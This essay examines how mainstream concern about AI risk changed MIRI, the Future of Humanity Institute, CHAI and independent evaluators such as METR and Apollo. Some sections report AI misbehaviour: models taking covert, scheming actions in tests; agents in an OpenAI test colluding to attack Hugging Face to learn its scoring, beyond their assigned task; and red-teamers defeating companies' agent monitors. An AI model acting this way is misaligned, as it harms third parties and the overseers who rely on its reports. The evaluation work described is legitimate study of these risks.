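MIRI started a new programme in 2017. Almost all modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, in which a computer makes many small adjustments to a model to reduce its errors. The resulting systems are hard to understand, so MIRI looked for a different foundation that would be transparent from the start. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), Soares announced that MIRI would keep results internal unless someone specifically decided to release them.

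He gave two mathematical examples to explain why. Interval arithmetic calculates an upper and a lower limit for each result, so users know how large the error could be. It makes calculations safer without making them faster, and nobody would worry about publishing it. Probability theory doesn't by itself enable a computer to recognise a cat, but it was central to discovering the methods that do. MIRI could not tell in advance which example its ideas would resemble. If they were like probability theory, publishing them might speed up the development of dangerous systems.

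Soares also said that MIRI's researchers had been avoiding some ideas because they did not yet know whether it would be safe to share them. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing they discussed would be shared outside the group. In any case, he thought outsiders were getting little from MIRI's early work, since AI researchers didn't use logical induction and readers often misunderstood why MIRI had studied it.

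MIRI expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. It would have more trouble recruiting, get less outside criticism and find it harder to persuade donors. Soares said these drawbacks were why MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier. It could accept them in 2018 because money was less scarce and because, since the Puerto Rico conference, outreach no longer seemed to be what MIRI did best. It seemed to him that most research motivated by concern about advanced AI was now aimed at building the field or influencing others.

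Endorsement had made reviewers and donors more receptive to MIRI, which, oddly, used this freedom to stop explaining itself to them. A specialist can reasonably follow the argument about complements, leaving outreach to newcomers and concentrating on work that only it will do. But Cotra's objection to secret work, that it gets little criticism, applies here too.

### The programme stalls

In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He wasn't sure whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. They had also given up because they were moving too slowly to finish before others built powerful AI.

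Some staff left and others tried to rescue parts of the programme. MIRI had expected to spend about $6.8 million in 2020 but spent slightly more than $7.4 million. It received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy that year. Commenting years later on *MIRI’s 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee said that a research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had resulted in "(essentially) nothing".

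An ambitious project can fail without having been a mistake. But secrecy makes the failure of MIRI's 2017 programme more wasteful, because outside researchers can't see which approaches MIRI tried and may try them again. It also prevents donors from telling whether the programme was a poor bet or an unlucky one.

MIRI's older theoretical work continued, some of it in public. MIRI reported that a leading philosophy journal had accepted a paper on decision theory by Soares and Ben Levinstein. Vanessa Kosoy, whose unpublished draft had divided Open Philanthropy's reviewers in 2016, published a revised version with Alex Appel in a logic journal in 2020. These successes suggest MIRI's work could satisfy academics, but they don't show that it helps with alignment. MIRI warned that its published work did not represent its research as a whole.

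Soares had once said that he would lose confidence in MIRI if, among other things, he learned that he had been wrong about what research outsiders could do. But in 2020 MIRI's leaders were still pessimistic about most alternatives to its own programme, including the popular ones. A sceptic could reply that they would probably have thought so however good the alternatives were. Still, MIRI ended its technical programme because it disappointed the people running it, not because a company or university had done the same thing better.

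MIRI's people may have been more useful than its research programme. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research both used to work there. MIRI also helped set up an office for Redwood and other groups, and often directed applicants to Redwood when they didn't suit MIRI's narrower research. In 2016 Open Philanthropy expected a grant to MIRI to increase the supply of safety researchers, which looks like a better prediction than its guess that MIRI's research might improve. How much MIRI contributed is hard to know, because people who cared enough about AI risk to work there might well have entered the field anyway.

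### From alignment research to a campaign for a halt

In January 2024 MIRI (2024) announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. Malo Bourgon, its chief executive, wrote that alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent extinction. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to stop the development of AI systems smarter than people until they understood such systems far better. If governments were unwilling, it wanted them at least to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project later.

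Bourgon linked this change directly to endorsement, citing the public warnings by Hinton and Bengio and the 2023 statement about extinction. He also said that policymakers and the public had been more receptive than MIRI expected. At a United States Senate forum, the majority leader had opened by asking those present, including Bourgon, how likely they thought AI was to lead to doomsday.

In 2018 MIRI said that outreach was crowded and that others could do it. In 2023 it made outreach its main work, even though far more people were by then talking about the risk. The two decisions are easier to reconcile given their different audiences. In 2018 MIRI meant efforts to interest AI researchers in safety, which mainstream endorsement later made less necessary. By 2023 endorsement had also made it possible to take the case to governments, and MIRI was trying to persuade them to stop the AI companies.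 Few of the newcomers to the debate wanted the companies stopped, and many worked for them.

Some people close to MIRI disagreed with the change. Lisa Thiergart, who worked there, wrote in a footnote to the announcement that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium and long term. She wanted technical work that would help regulators, such as measurable safety standards, and expected that over the next few years influencing company decision makers would achieve more than regulation. One reader argued that only 10 or 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that alignment couldn't be solved in time.

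Another reader worried that if MIRI insisted alignment was extremely hard and the field then appeared to make progress, people might stop listening to its other warnings, even if the progress was illusory. MIRI's supporters answered that it should say what it believed and lose credibility if it was wrong. This approach is honest, but it makes the value of MIRI's campaign depend partly on how well present-day models behave. By late 2025, Garriga-Alonso and others were citing models' good behaviour as a reason to think alignment was nearly solved.

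MIRI had changed direction several times before it had many mainstream allies, as Bourgon's own history shows:

| Period | MIRI's main aim |
|---|---|
| 2000 to about 2003 | Build AI smarter than people as quickly as possible, on the assumption that it would also be more moral |
| About 2003 to 2006 | Study how to make such AI safe |
| About 2006 to 2012 | Build communities concerned with existential risk and clear thinking |
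| 2013 to 2016 | Do theoretical alignment research and help the new field to start well |
| 2017 to 2020 | Look for new foundations for AI, mostly in secret |
| 2021 and 2022 | Search for better plans and explain its views |
| From 2023 | Campaign for an international halt |

MIRI has changed its main aim every few years, so it would probably have done so again after 2014 even without mainstream endorsement. Endorsement explains the direction MIRI chose in 2023 better than it explains the decision to change.

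### The book and the draft treaty

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and it reached seventh place on the New York Times non-fiction list. Bengio, former central banker Ben Bernanke and a retired three-star general endorsed it, though reviews ranged from enthusiastic to dismissive. Producing and promoting the book cost MIRI far more than it earned.

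MIRI said members of Congress had told its staff that the book influenced their thinking, and that conversations with policymakers had become more productive over the year. It admitted it was too early to assess the book with confidence. Politicians are often polite to authors, so a bill or a vote would be better evidence of the book's influence.

MIRI's Technical Governance Team works on how a halt could operate in practice. It has studied whether governments could monitor the computing power that advanced AI needs, and it has drafted an international agreement. It also took part in the working groups for the European Union's code of practice on AI. In late 2025 one of its researchers was invited to speak about verification to the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers, and Bourgon was invited to testify before a Canadian parliamentary committee.

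Endorsement has probably increased the value of MIRI's work most in chip monitoring. A method of monitoring computer chips could be one of the tools that company employees asked for in *Pacing the Frontier*, and it could serve people who want a short pause as well as those who want a halt. But much of MIRI's other work is campaigning for a halt, which the signatories did not ask for, and other groups can also study chips. A donor who mainly wants better verification should compare MIRI's governance team with those groups.

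The two large gifts of early 2026 gave MIRI enough money to expand this work. It is still unclear whether governments will use anything MIRI has drafted.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 with money from the entrepreneur James Martin. For the first few years it had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that the researchers sometimes worked on less relevant subjects to bring in funding. For example, an early European Union grant paid for a study of human enhancement, such as the use of drugs to improve thinking.

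The Future of Humanity Institute looked for important subjects that universities were ignoring, tried to show that research on them was possible, and hoped to hand them over once other people took them up. Artificial intelligence became its main subject largely by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risk in general, but the chapter on AI kept growing until it became *Superintelligence*. He showed an early manuscript to participants at a conference in January 2011, where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind was one of the speakers. Stuart Russell gave the main address at another of the institute's conferences in 2013.

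The institute therefore knew two of the most influential signatories of the 2015 letter well before they signed it. It may not have convinced them, since people already interested in the subject were the most likely to come. But it gave them somewhere to discuss the subject seriously when few universities did.

According to its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute faced growing administrative difficulties within Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. In 2020 the faculty stopped the institute from raising money or hiring, and in late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. Ough recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that a short statement replaced its website that day.

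From the dates alone, a reader might conclude that endorsement had made the Future of Humanity Institute unnecessary. The institute's own statement says that AI companies, governments and other research centres now study topics that once barely survived at the edge of a single philosophy department. The institute had also dropped subjects before, moving most of its effort away from human enhancement around 2010 because AI and global catastrophes seemed more important.

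The details point to university administration instead. The freeze began three years before the 2023 statement, when AI risk attracted much less money and government interest. The ban on fundraising suggests that donors were still interested, since it would have been unnecessary otherwise. The faculty would also have had little reason to care whether companies were now studying the same questions.

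This account comes almost entirely from the institute's side, and the faculty may have had good reasons for its actions. The institute's statement gives no reason for the freeze, and Sandberg admits his history is neither complete nor unbiased. The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate* also blames bureaucracy, but it relies on Sandberg, so it isn't independent support.

Whatever the reasons for the freeze, after 2020 an additional dollar or researcher could achieve almost nothing at the institute, however good its research was, because it could not accept either. Agreement among AI scientists did not protect it, because they had no say in how a philosophy faculty ran its affairs.

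The world probably lost less than the institute's whole output when it closed, because its former staff have continued similar work elsewhere and its AI governance group had already become an independent organisation. But those researchers now mostly work at organisations with a defined subject. The institute was particularly good at finding subjects that nobody had taken up yet, and that skill is no less useful because one of those subjects succeeded. In its last years it was working on whether AI systems might be conscious and what people might owe them, questions that had far fewer specialists than alignment did.

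### A specialist centre in a mainstream department

CHAI began in 2016 with Stuart Russell as its head. He had written the leading AI textbook with Peter Norvig, and its 2009 edition discussed Yudkowsky's ideas. He was also an adviser to MIRI and had won one of the Future of Life Institute's grants in 2015. Russell was a mainstream AI researcher with close ties to the specialists, so CHAI is not a clear example of newcomers taking over.

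Open Philanthropy thought research on AI risk would work best in close contact with current machine learning, and complained that MIRI had little of this contact, while CHAI had plenty. It gave CHAI $5.5 million, eleven times what it gave MIRI the same year, but CHAI's grant covered five years. CHAI's grant was about twice as large as MIRI's per year, and MIRI's 2017 grant was slightly larger per year than CHAI's.

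CHAI's best-known research starts from the idea that a machine should try to satisfy a person's preferences while being unsure what they are, so it has to learn about them from what the person does. In its work on corrigible systems, MIRI had raised the problem of how to build a machine that won't resist being switched off, and CHAI's approach offers a possible answer.

Suppose a machine is considering an action with a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it acts at once, the expected value is 2, and if it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it proposes the action and waits, an owner who knows which case is true will allow a good action and stop a bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The machine does best by leaving the off switch alone, because the owner's decision gives it information.

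The incentive to wait weakens as the machine becomes more confident. Suppose the machine is 95% sure that the action is good, and its owner makes the wrong choice 10% of the time. Acting at once is worth 9 and waiting is worth only 8.5, so by its own estimate the machine does better to ignore her. Yet people would most want to stop it when its confidence is mistaken. CHAI's approach therefore clarified the problem and solved part of it, but a designer still has to make sure that the machine stays uncertain for the right reasons.

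Like MIRI's research, this work was about idealised agents, but it used concepts familiar to AI researchers, and the main conferences accepted it. AI companies have not built their language models on the full theory. They do train models on people's judgements of the models' answers, which depends on the related idea of using evidence to learn what people want, but researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the main method largely in parallel. CHAI probably did more to make the problem a respectable research topic than to develop the method companies now use.

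CHAI also trained people who moved into influential jobs. Rohin Shah went from CHAI to Google DeepMind, and Adam Gleave founded FAR.AI. Anca Dragan, one of the Berkeley professors who developed the theory, later took charge of AI safety and alignment at DeepMind. A doctoral student who wanted to work on alignment at CHAI could get an ordinary computer science degree and supervision from well-known professors, neither of which MIRI could offer.

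Some of this would have happened without CHAI. Russell was already working on the subject, and a professor of his standing could have found money for a few students. Most of Berkeley's doctoral students would have become successful AI researchers anyway, so CHAI's contribution was to steer some of them towards safety. Shah had started his doctorate in another part of computer science, which suggests that CHAI did steer him. In 2025 CHAI was still small compared with the companies that hired its graduates.

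### How far the comparison goes

Donors chose CHAI and MIRI for different reasons. CHAI had a strong department, a famous director in Stuart Russell, and students whom any laboratory would have wanted. MIRI took on problems that it expected academics to avoid. Any difference in their results therefore reflects the people and the problems as well as the setting, so CHAI's easier relations with mainstream researchers don't show that donors should have preferred it from the start.

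All three organisations are also unusually well known. Studying small AI-risk groups that ran out of money and closed without a public statement would better show how often endorsement draws donors away, but such groups leave few records. A fairer test would follow every specialist group that existed in 2014, along with similar institutes in fields that never gained mainstream support. Even then, so few groups existed in 2014 that chance could strongly affect the results.

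Endorsement also coincided with rapid progress in deep learning, which would have affected all three organisations anyway. That progress made MIRI's search for a different kind of AI look less likely to finish in time, and it made CHAI's graduates more attractive to companies. Large individual gifts and a dispute inside one Oxford faculty had separate effects on the organisations.

No mainstream group made any of the three redundant by doing its work better, though three cases can't establish that this is rare. They do show why a donor should judge an organisation by its current work rather than its name. The MIRI employee who commented on its 2025 fundraiser called it almost a ship of Theseus, meaning that nearly all its original parts had been replaced. Someone who admired MIRI's work on logical induction in 2016 and donated ten years later would mostly have been funding publicity and treaty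 drafting. That may be a better use of the money, but the case for it has to rest on the new work.

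## Independent evaluators working with AI laboratories

Evaluation seems to be the specialist work most likely to have gained value from mainstream endorsement. Independent evaluators, which test or investigate AI systems they did not build, usually need a company to give them access, whereas MIRI could work on logical induction without any company's permission. Companies have little reason to give access unless they accept that their systems might be dangerous, or want others to see that they take the possibility seriously. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives both kinds of reason, saying that outside testers can notice what the company's staff have missed and make its safety claims easier to trust.

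### METR and Apollo Research

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a Californian non-profit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. It began as a team inside another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, and became independent at the end of 2023, according to METR's *Updates*. It published its first tests, of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, in March 2023, two months before the heads of both companies signed the statement on extinction risk from AI.

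In November 2026 METR listed 27 technical and six operations staff, in addition to its leaders and policy team. Its first large grant came in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a group of donors that gave about $38 million for work by METR and the research institute RAND. About $17 million of this was for METR, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). By August 2026 METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

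METR refuses money from AI companies but uses large amounts of free access to their models. Barnes, who founded METR, once said it was open to donations from laboratory employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and their donations made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses donations from anyone employed by a leading AI company.

Apollo Research opened in London in May 2023 and specialises in studying scheming by AI systems. Open Philanthropy gave it $2,178,700 for general support, after an earlier grant. Apollo tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024, and reports that it ran evaluations for all the major laboratories in 2025.

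In January 2026 Apollo announced that it would become a public benefit corporation, a company whose legal purpose includes a social mission. Apollo Research (2026) cited "quickly growing market demand" for its research and evaluations as one reason, and it set up a separate team to build products that monitor AI agents. So Apollo, unlike METR, expects customers to pay for some of its work. The change is good evidence that endorsement created demand. But donors have less reason to fund work that customers will buy, and a company that sells to AI developers has more to lose by criticising them.

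Companies also took up one of METR's early ideas. In 2023 METR promoted policies that commit a developer to stronger safeguards once tests show that its models have reached certain levels of capability. By December 2025 METR was comparing twelve published policies of roughly this kind. Some companies might have written one without METR's influence, and a published policy helps only if the company is willing to follow it.

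### The time horizon

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, let an AI system attempt the same tasks, and fit a curve that relates the system's success rate to the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of about 4 hours and 49 minutes for that model, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. On METR's curve, the odds of success fall by the same proportion each time the task length doubles, and these two figures imply a fall of about a third per doubling.

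Forecasters liked the measure because hours of human work are a familiar unit and, unlike an exam score, have no maximum. The horizon had also doubled about every seven months in METR's original data, so the trend was easy to extrapolate. The measure also gave laboratories an outside view of their progress. METR's *Why donate?* calls the research central to forecasts of when AI will have transformative effects. METR has a reason to put this strongly on a fundraising page, but people with no stake in its fundraising use the same kind of evidence. Hubinger, for example, cited growth in task length when he argued that the gap between successive models was widening.

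By mid-2026 METR could no longer measure the strongest models robustly. In January METR (2026) had increased the number of tasks in its set from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. With so few long tasks, a handful of lucky or unlucky attempts can move a strong model's estimate by hours. The upper limit of the estimate for Opus 4.5 had been more than 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited data. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on METR's own judgement about what to detect in the model's attempts and how to treat what it detected.

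Longer tasks would help with the shortage of data, but they are expensive because METR has to pay a professional for a month to find out whether a task takes a month. A laboratory could easily afford this, but people would have less reason to trust a test that a company made to measure its own models. Donations to an independent group are therefore more useful than the laboratories' much larger budgets might suggest, provided the group can find a way to handle the doubtful attempts.

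### Apollo's study with OpenAI

In September 2025 Apollo and OpenAI published a joint study of scheming, summarised in OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025). They built tests for "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task, and found such behaviour in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

OpenAI supplied two of its models, o3 and o4-mini, for an attempt to reduce the behaviour. The method trained each model to read and reason about a written set of rules against scheming before acting. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of cases in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. Rare but serious failures remained. The models may also have become better at noticing when they were being tested, in which case the improvement outside tests would be smaller.

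Apollo could not have trained OpenAI's models, so OpenAI's participation plainly made Apollo's tests more useful. It is harder to say what OpenAI would have done without Apollo. OpenAI had plenty of researchers who could write tests, but Apollo had been studying scheming since before o1 was released, and probably saved OpenAI time. The study doesn't resolve the complaint that a small, overlapping group of people writes most of the papers on scheming, since Apollo was among the groups the critics meant, or close to them.

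### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents undergoing an OpenAI cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) addresses seven agreed questions about what the agents did, how they worked together and why they joined in. OpenAI's own investigation, its planned remedies and some earlier incidents were outside its scope.

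The team expected to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six. OpenAI invited it back twice, first after it questioned how OpenAI had compiled the data and again after it pointed out that the data were incomplete. The team eventually saw about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. OpenAI didn't pay for the work, but it provided roughly $400,000 worth of free model use.

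Wijk and colleagues found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack, although each was supposed to work in isolation. The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test's automatic scoring worked, and less at stealing the answers. Some agents joined even though they recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task.

OpenAI drew on these findings for its own report, which the team had not agreed to check and did not see before publication. The public therefore got a second account, written by people who did not work for OpenAI and with many gaps of its own, rather than an independent audit of OpenAI's account. The team's questions also led OpenAI to produce fuller data, which is a more definite achievement than any difference of emphasis between the two reports.

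The investigation had serious limits. METR had argued in July that a full inquiry into such an incident could take weeks or months, The Decoder reported. The team had only six days, so it left much of the reading to AI agents, whose summaries, Greenblatt later wrote, were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". OpenAI could remove any non-public information. It let the team publish only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100, so the team paraphrased others. The team stated that the report noted any other removals important to its conclusions.

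The team acknowledges in a footnote that it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and that this influenced some of its decisions while drafting and editing. It stood by its conclusions, but any investigator who hoped to be asked back would face the same pressure, however well funded.

### Reviews and tests of safeguards

METR has nevertheless criticised a company publicly and kept working with it. In May 2026 it reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI systems automating AI research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR 2026). Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used its models, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to provide much evidence about risk. In October and November METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's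 next risk report.

Earlier in the year, METR organised a broader exercise to assess the danger from AI agents that companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Testing before public release can't deal with this danger, because a company may use a model internally for months before selling it, or never sell it. Academics and other outsiders would have found such a study almost impossible without the companies' cooperation.

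The best evidence about marginal value comes from two smaller projects. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee also found several. Both companies have far more security staff than METR, but one or two outsiders still found faults in three weeks that were apparently new to the companies. These exercises work like the "breaker-mode" that Critch recommended in 2015. Later testers may find less if the companies learn from the first ones.

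### Governments and other testers

Government institutes now do similar testing. The UK AI Security Institute, which also gives grants for alignment research, has more staff than METR and tests leading models before their release. In 2025 its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI combined them with a trick aimed at the AI agent itself, in an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI worked with both institutes on such problems and praised their expertise in national security, which a small non-profit would struggle to match.

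This probably reduces the value of another specialist who tests whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The overlap is smaller for loss of control. The UK AI Security Institute donates to METR as well as partnering with it, and METR has a contract to give the European Union's AI Office technical advice. Governments sometimes pay for work they could do themselves, but the money is some evidence that they find METR's work useful alongside their own.

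Public money doesn't guarantee more time with a model either. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects dates showing that the British institute and Apollo each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week, and had two weeks for an OpenAI model in November 2025.

AI companies can also test one another. OpenAI reported that in the summer of 2025 it and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models. A competitor has skilled staff and a strong incentive to look for faults. But the exercise covered only models that were already public, and neither company is likely to show its main rival how it trains its next model.

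Commercial evaluators are another alternative. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that its models had been tested by METR, Apollo, the two government institutes and Pattern Labs, a security firm now called Irregular. Irregular later ran a test that was supposed to be isolated from the internet, but according to OpenAI, a set-up mistake gave the models access. Meta has also blamed a 2026 breach on a misconfiguration by Irregular.

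Government and non-profit evaluators have had such problems too. OpenAI described another incident during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given the models internet access. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, and believed that nobody had obtained sensitive information. Testers often need to run models with some safeguards switched off, so each additional tester adds risk. A donor who pays for a new evaluator should also ask about its security.

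### Access and staff

METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 evaluations, reviews and investigations of particular models and companies. Companies cooperated in 19 of them. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose models anyone can download and test. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* complained in late 2025 that DeepSeek had released a new model without any sign that it had tested the model's safety. Specialists can do some of that testing without the developer's agreement, but they can't see how the developer trained the model or uses it internally.

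A company that provides access can set conditions. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve what METR published. METR disclosed this at the top of its post, so readers can take it into account, but they can't tell from the disclosure whether the review changed anything.

Laboratories also compete with evaluators for researchers. Barnes described hiring excellent researchers as the main limit on METR's work, and said that the pay offered by AI companies made fundraising more important. Two safety researchers, Mikita Balesni of Apollo and Tomek Korbak of the UK AI Security Institute, later worked at OpenAI. Evaluators also recruit from one another. By November 2026 METR listed Greenblatt among its staff, which was a gain for METR but not for the field. A donor who helps an evaluator hire should therefore ask where the new researcher would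 otherwise have worked.

It is also unclear how much even a well-staffed evaluator can learn. Alex Mallen of Redwood said it is very hard to make sure results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" of a test, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Anka Reuel, a doctoral student at Stanford who works on AI evaluation, said the difficulty grows as researchers move from single models to groups of agents, because many more things can affect the outcome. This is a reason to fund better methods before funding more tests with the current ones.

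### New demand in autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised similar access. Two months earlier, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), evaluators had occupied "a relatively sleepy corner" of the AI industry. The summer's incidents and the public alarm that followed probably did more to change this than any shift in scientific opinion. But the pledges also matched what the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* had wanted, because an evaluator inside a company is well placed to check whether it has slowed down.

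At the end of September, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord. They agreed, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, and the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies still largely control what outsiders may see and publish.

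State law may prove a steadier source of demand than pledges, which companies can drop when keeping them becomes inconvenient. Illinois has an audit law for AI developers, and California has a registry of auditors. But routine audits may mostly create business for firms that charge for them, as they have in accounting. METR accepts no fees for assessments, so it has to fund each extra one from donations.

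The demand has also produced a new specialist organisation. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. It published a framework with four levels of assurance for audits, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). With common standards, readers could distinguish a week of testing from a thorough inspection, even if companies called both independent audits.

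### Who is independent

Anthropic chose Accenture, a large consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, would lead the work. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Anthropic would pay Accenture directly, though it thought the money should eventually come from governments or a shared fund.

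On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Hinton, published a letter on what independence should require. They said an evaluator should not belong to a leading AI company, do other significant business with one, or receive payment that depends on its findings. Accenture has other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies set up a joint business group, and Accenture announced plans to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. Non-profit evaluators would benefit if such competitors were ruled out, but the conflict of interest is real, because a consultancy that helps to sell Claude has a reason to avoid finding that Claude is unsafe.

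David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR refuses company money, but this only partly answers his criticism, because friendships and a shared outlook can influence an unpaid evaluator. METR's critical review of Anthropic's report in May is better evidence that it can disagree with the company when it matters.

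Independent funding may also have strengthened METR's position in negotiations. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic and OpenAI had both wanted considerable control over what evaluators published because they feared that findings would reveal trade secrets. Anthropic later became more flexible. Under the terms it announced on 15 October, it can't veto METR's findings, and METR can object publicly to anything Anthropic removes. METR didn't need the contract to pay its staff, so it could refuse a bad agreement, while Anthropic had publicly promised to find credible evaluators.

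### What had happened by December 2026

Anthropic let six METR employees into its offices and gave them nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally protected material or the design of its models. OpenAI signed its agreements later, on 16 November, with METR, Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce, another research laboratory that evaluates AI models.

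| Evaluator and company | Work | Main terms | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Access similar to an employee's; no approval needed to publish, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Access in place by mid-October |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons section of a risk report | Anthropic must approve publication | Pilot review of an earlier report published; next review under way in October |
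| Faculty (Accenture) at Anthropic | Testing models and trying to make them misbehave | Anthropic pays | At an early stage in October |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | METR sets priorities within agreed limits | Agreement signed in November; a second assessment under discussion |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; no redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable | Agreement signed; two public reports planned |
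| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only internally | Agreement signed; a longer follow-up intended for early 2027 |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Agreement signed; some findings to be published |

METR and Apollo, both specialist organisations with charitable origins, hold three of the seven places in the table. The other four show that demand for evaluation doesn't always become demand for such organisations. Goodfire, for example, is a business that OpenAI reportedly considered buying for more than $5 billion before Goodfire declined. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, compares Goodfire's role to contract work for OpenAI.

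OpenAI's terms fall short of what Altman had promised. Apollo, for instance, can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. thezvi also noted that the engagements were short, that evaluators could not read the company's internal messages, and that none of them would check whether OpenAI followed its own safety commitments. In *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Mother Jones objected that OpenAI often approved the individual evaluators and chose which staff they could meet. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so the magazine isn't a neutral observer, but OpenAI itself acknowledged that METR's assessment was narrower than METR had proposed.

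In OpenAI's defence, the evaluators will see training data, unreleased models and monitoring records that outsiders almost never saw before 2026, and OpenAI describes these agreements as a first phase. Political pressure also contributed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House accord, and that California sued the company the same week over the Hugging Face attack and dozens of other incidents. If the pressure fades before the evaluators' reports appear, OpenAI may grant less access in later phases.

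A dispute over three dismissals at OpenAI could limit what evaluators learn. The company fired the three safety researchers in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Balesni and Korbak, believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI denied. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. Outsiders can't tell who is right about the dismissals, but even evaluators with excellent access to documents will miss a good deal if the staff who wrote them avoid talking to outsiders.

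The companies' new willingness to admit evaluators has therefore made skilled evaluators more useful, but donors had noticed this too. In November 2025, METR (2025) said it could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026 for each of its main lines of work. By the following August it had raised $71 million, about fourteen times that amount. METR is probably now shorter of researchers who can find what a company's own staff have missed than it is of money. Donations will matter more if they pay for measures of longer tasks, or let a less well-known evaluator turn down a laboratory's terms.
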